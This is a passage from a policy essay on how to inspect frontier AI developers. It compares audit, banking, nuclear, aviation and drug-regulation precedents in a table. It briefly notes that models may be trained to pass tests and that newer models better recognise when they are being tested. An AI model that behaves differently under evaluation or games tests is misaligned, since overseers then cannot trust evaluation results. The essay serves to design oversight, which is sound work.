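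Governments could instead wait until researchers agree on standards. A test that becomes law too early may measure the wrong thing, and developers may then train their models to pass it. Without good standards, auditors may also end up following a checklist without assessing the risks. These are strong arguments against basing release decisions on a single test score, but weaker ones against giving inspectors access, because researchers need evidence from inside the companies to write the standards. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimated the first core damage frequencies partly from equipment failure records at operating plants.

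On balance, the lack of standards, the pace of change and evaluation awareness favour giving inspectors discretion over giving them a fixed checklist, but these factors don't determine who should employ the inspectors. For now, much of the expertise is in private organisations, and the American centre is too small and too exposed to politics to do the job alone. Britain has a larger public institute, so it could reasonably rely more on government staff.

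| Precedent | Condition it depends on | Does the condition hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit opinions on company accounts | Agreed standards for judging the whole | No, though evaluators can check particular claims |
| Bank supervision | Skilled officials who can use their judgment without political pressure | Only partly, and least in the United States |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | Warning signs that a trained person can recognise in daily work | Partly, since nobody yet knows all the signs |
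| Aircraft certification | A design that stays fixed after approval | No |
| Laboratory emissions tests | A product that behaves the same in a test as in use | No, and newer models are better at recognising tests |
| Drug approval | Little danger to the public before sales begin | No, because developers use powerful models internally |
| Drug factory inspection | Reliable records of normal production | It could, if developers kept logs that nobody could secretly alter |
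| Nuclear material accounting | A physical material that inspectors can measure | Partly for chips and electricity, but not for weights |
| Notified bodies and classification societies | Many capable inspectors, and customers who notice bad work | Not yet |
| Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat | Auditors with similar skills, and measurements that others can repeat | For some model tests, but not for judgments about a company |
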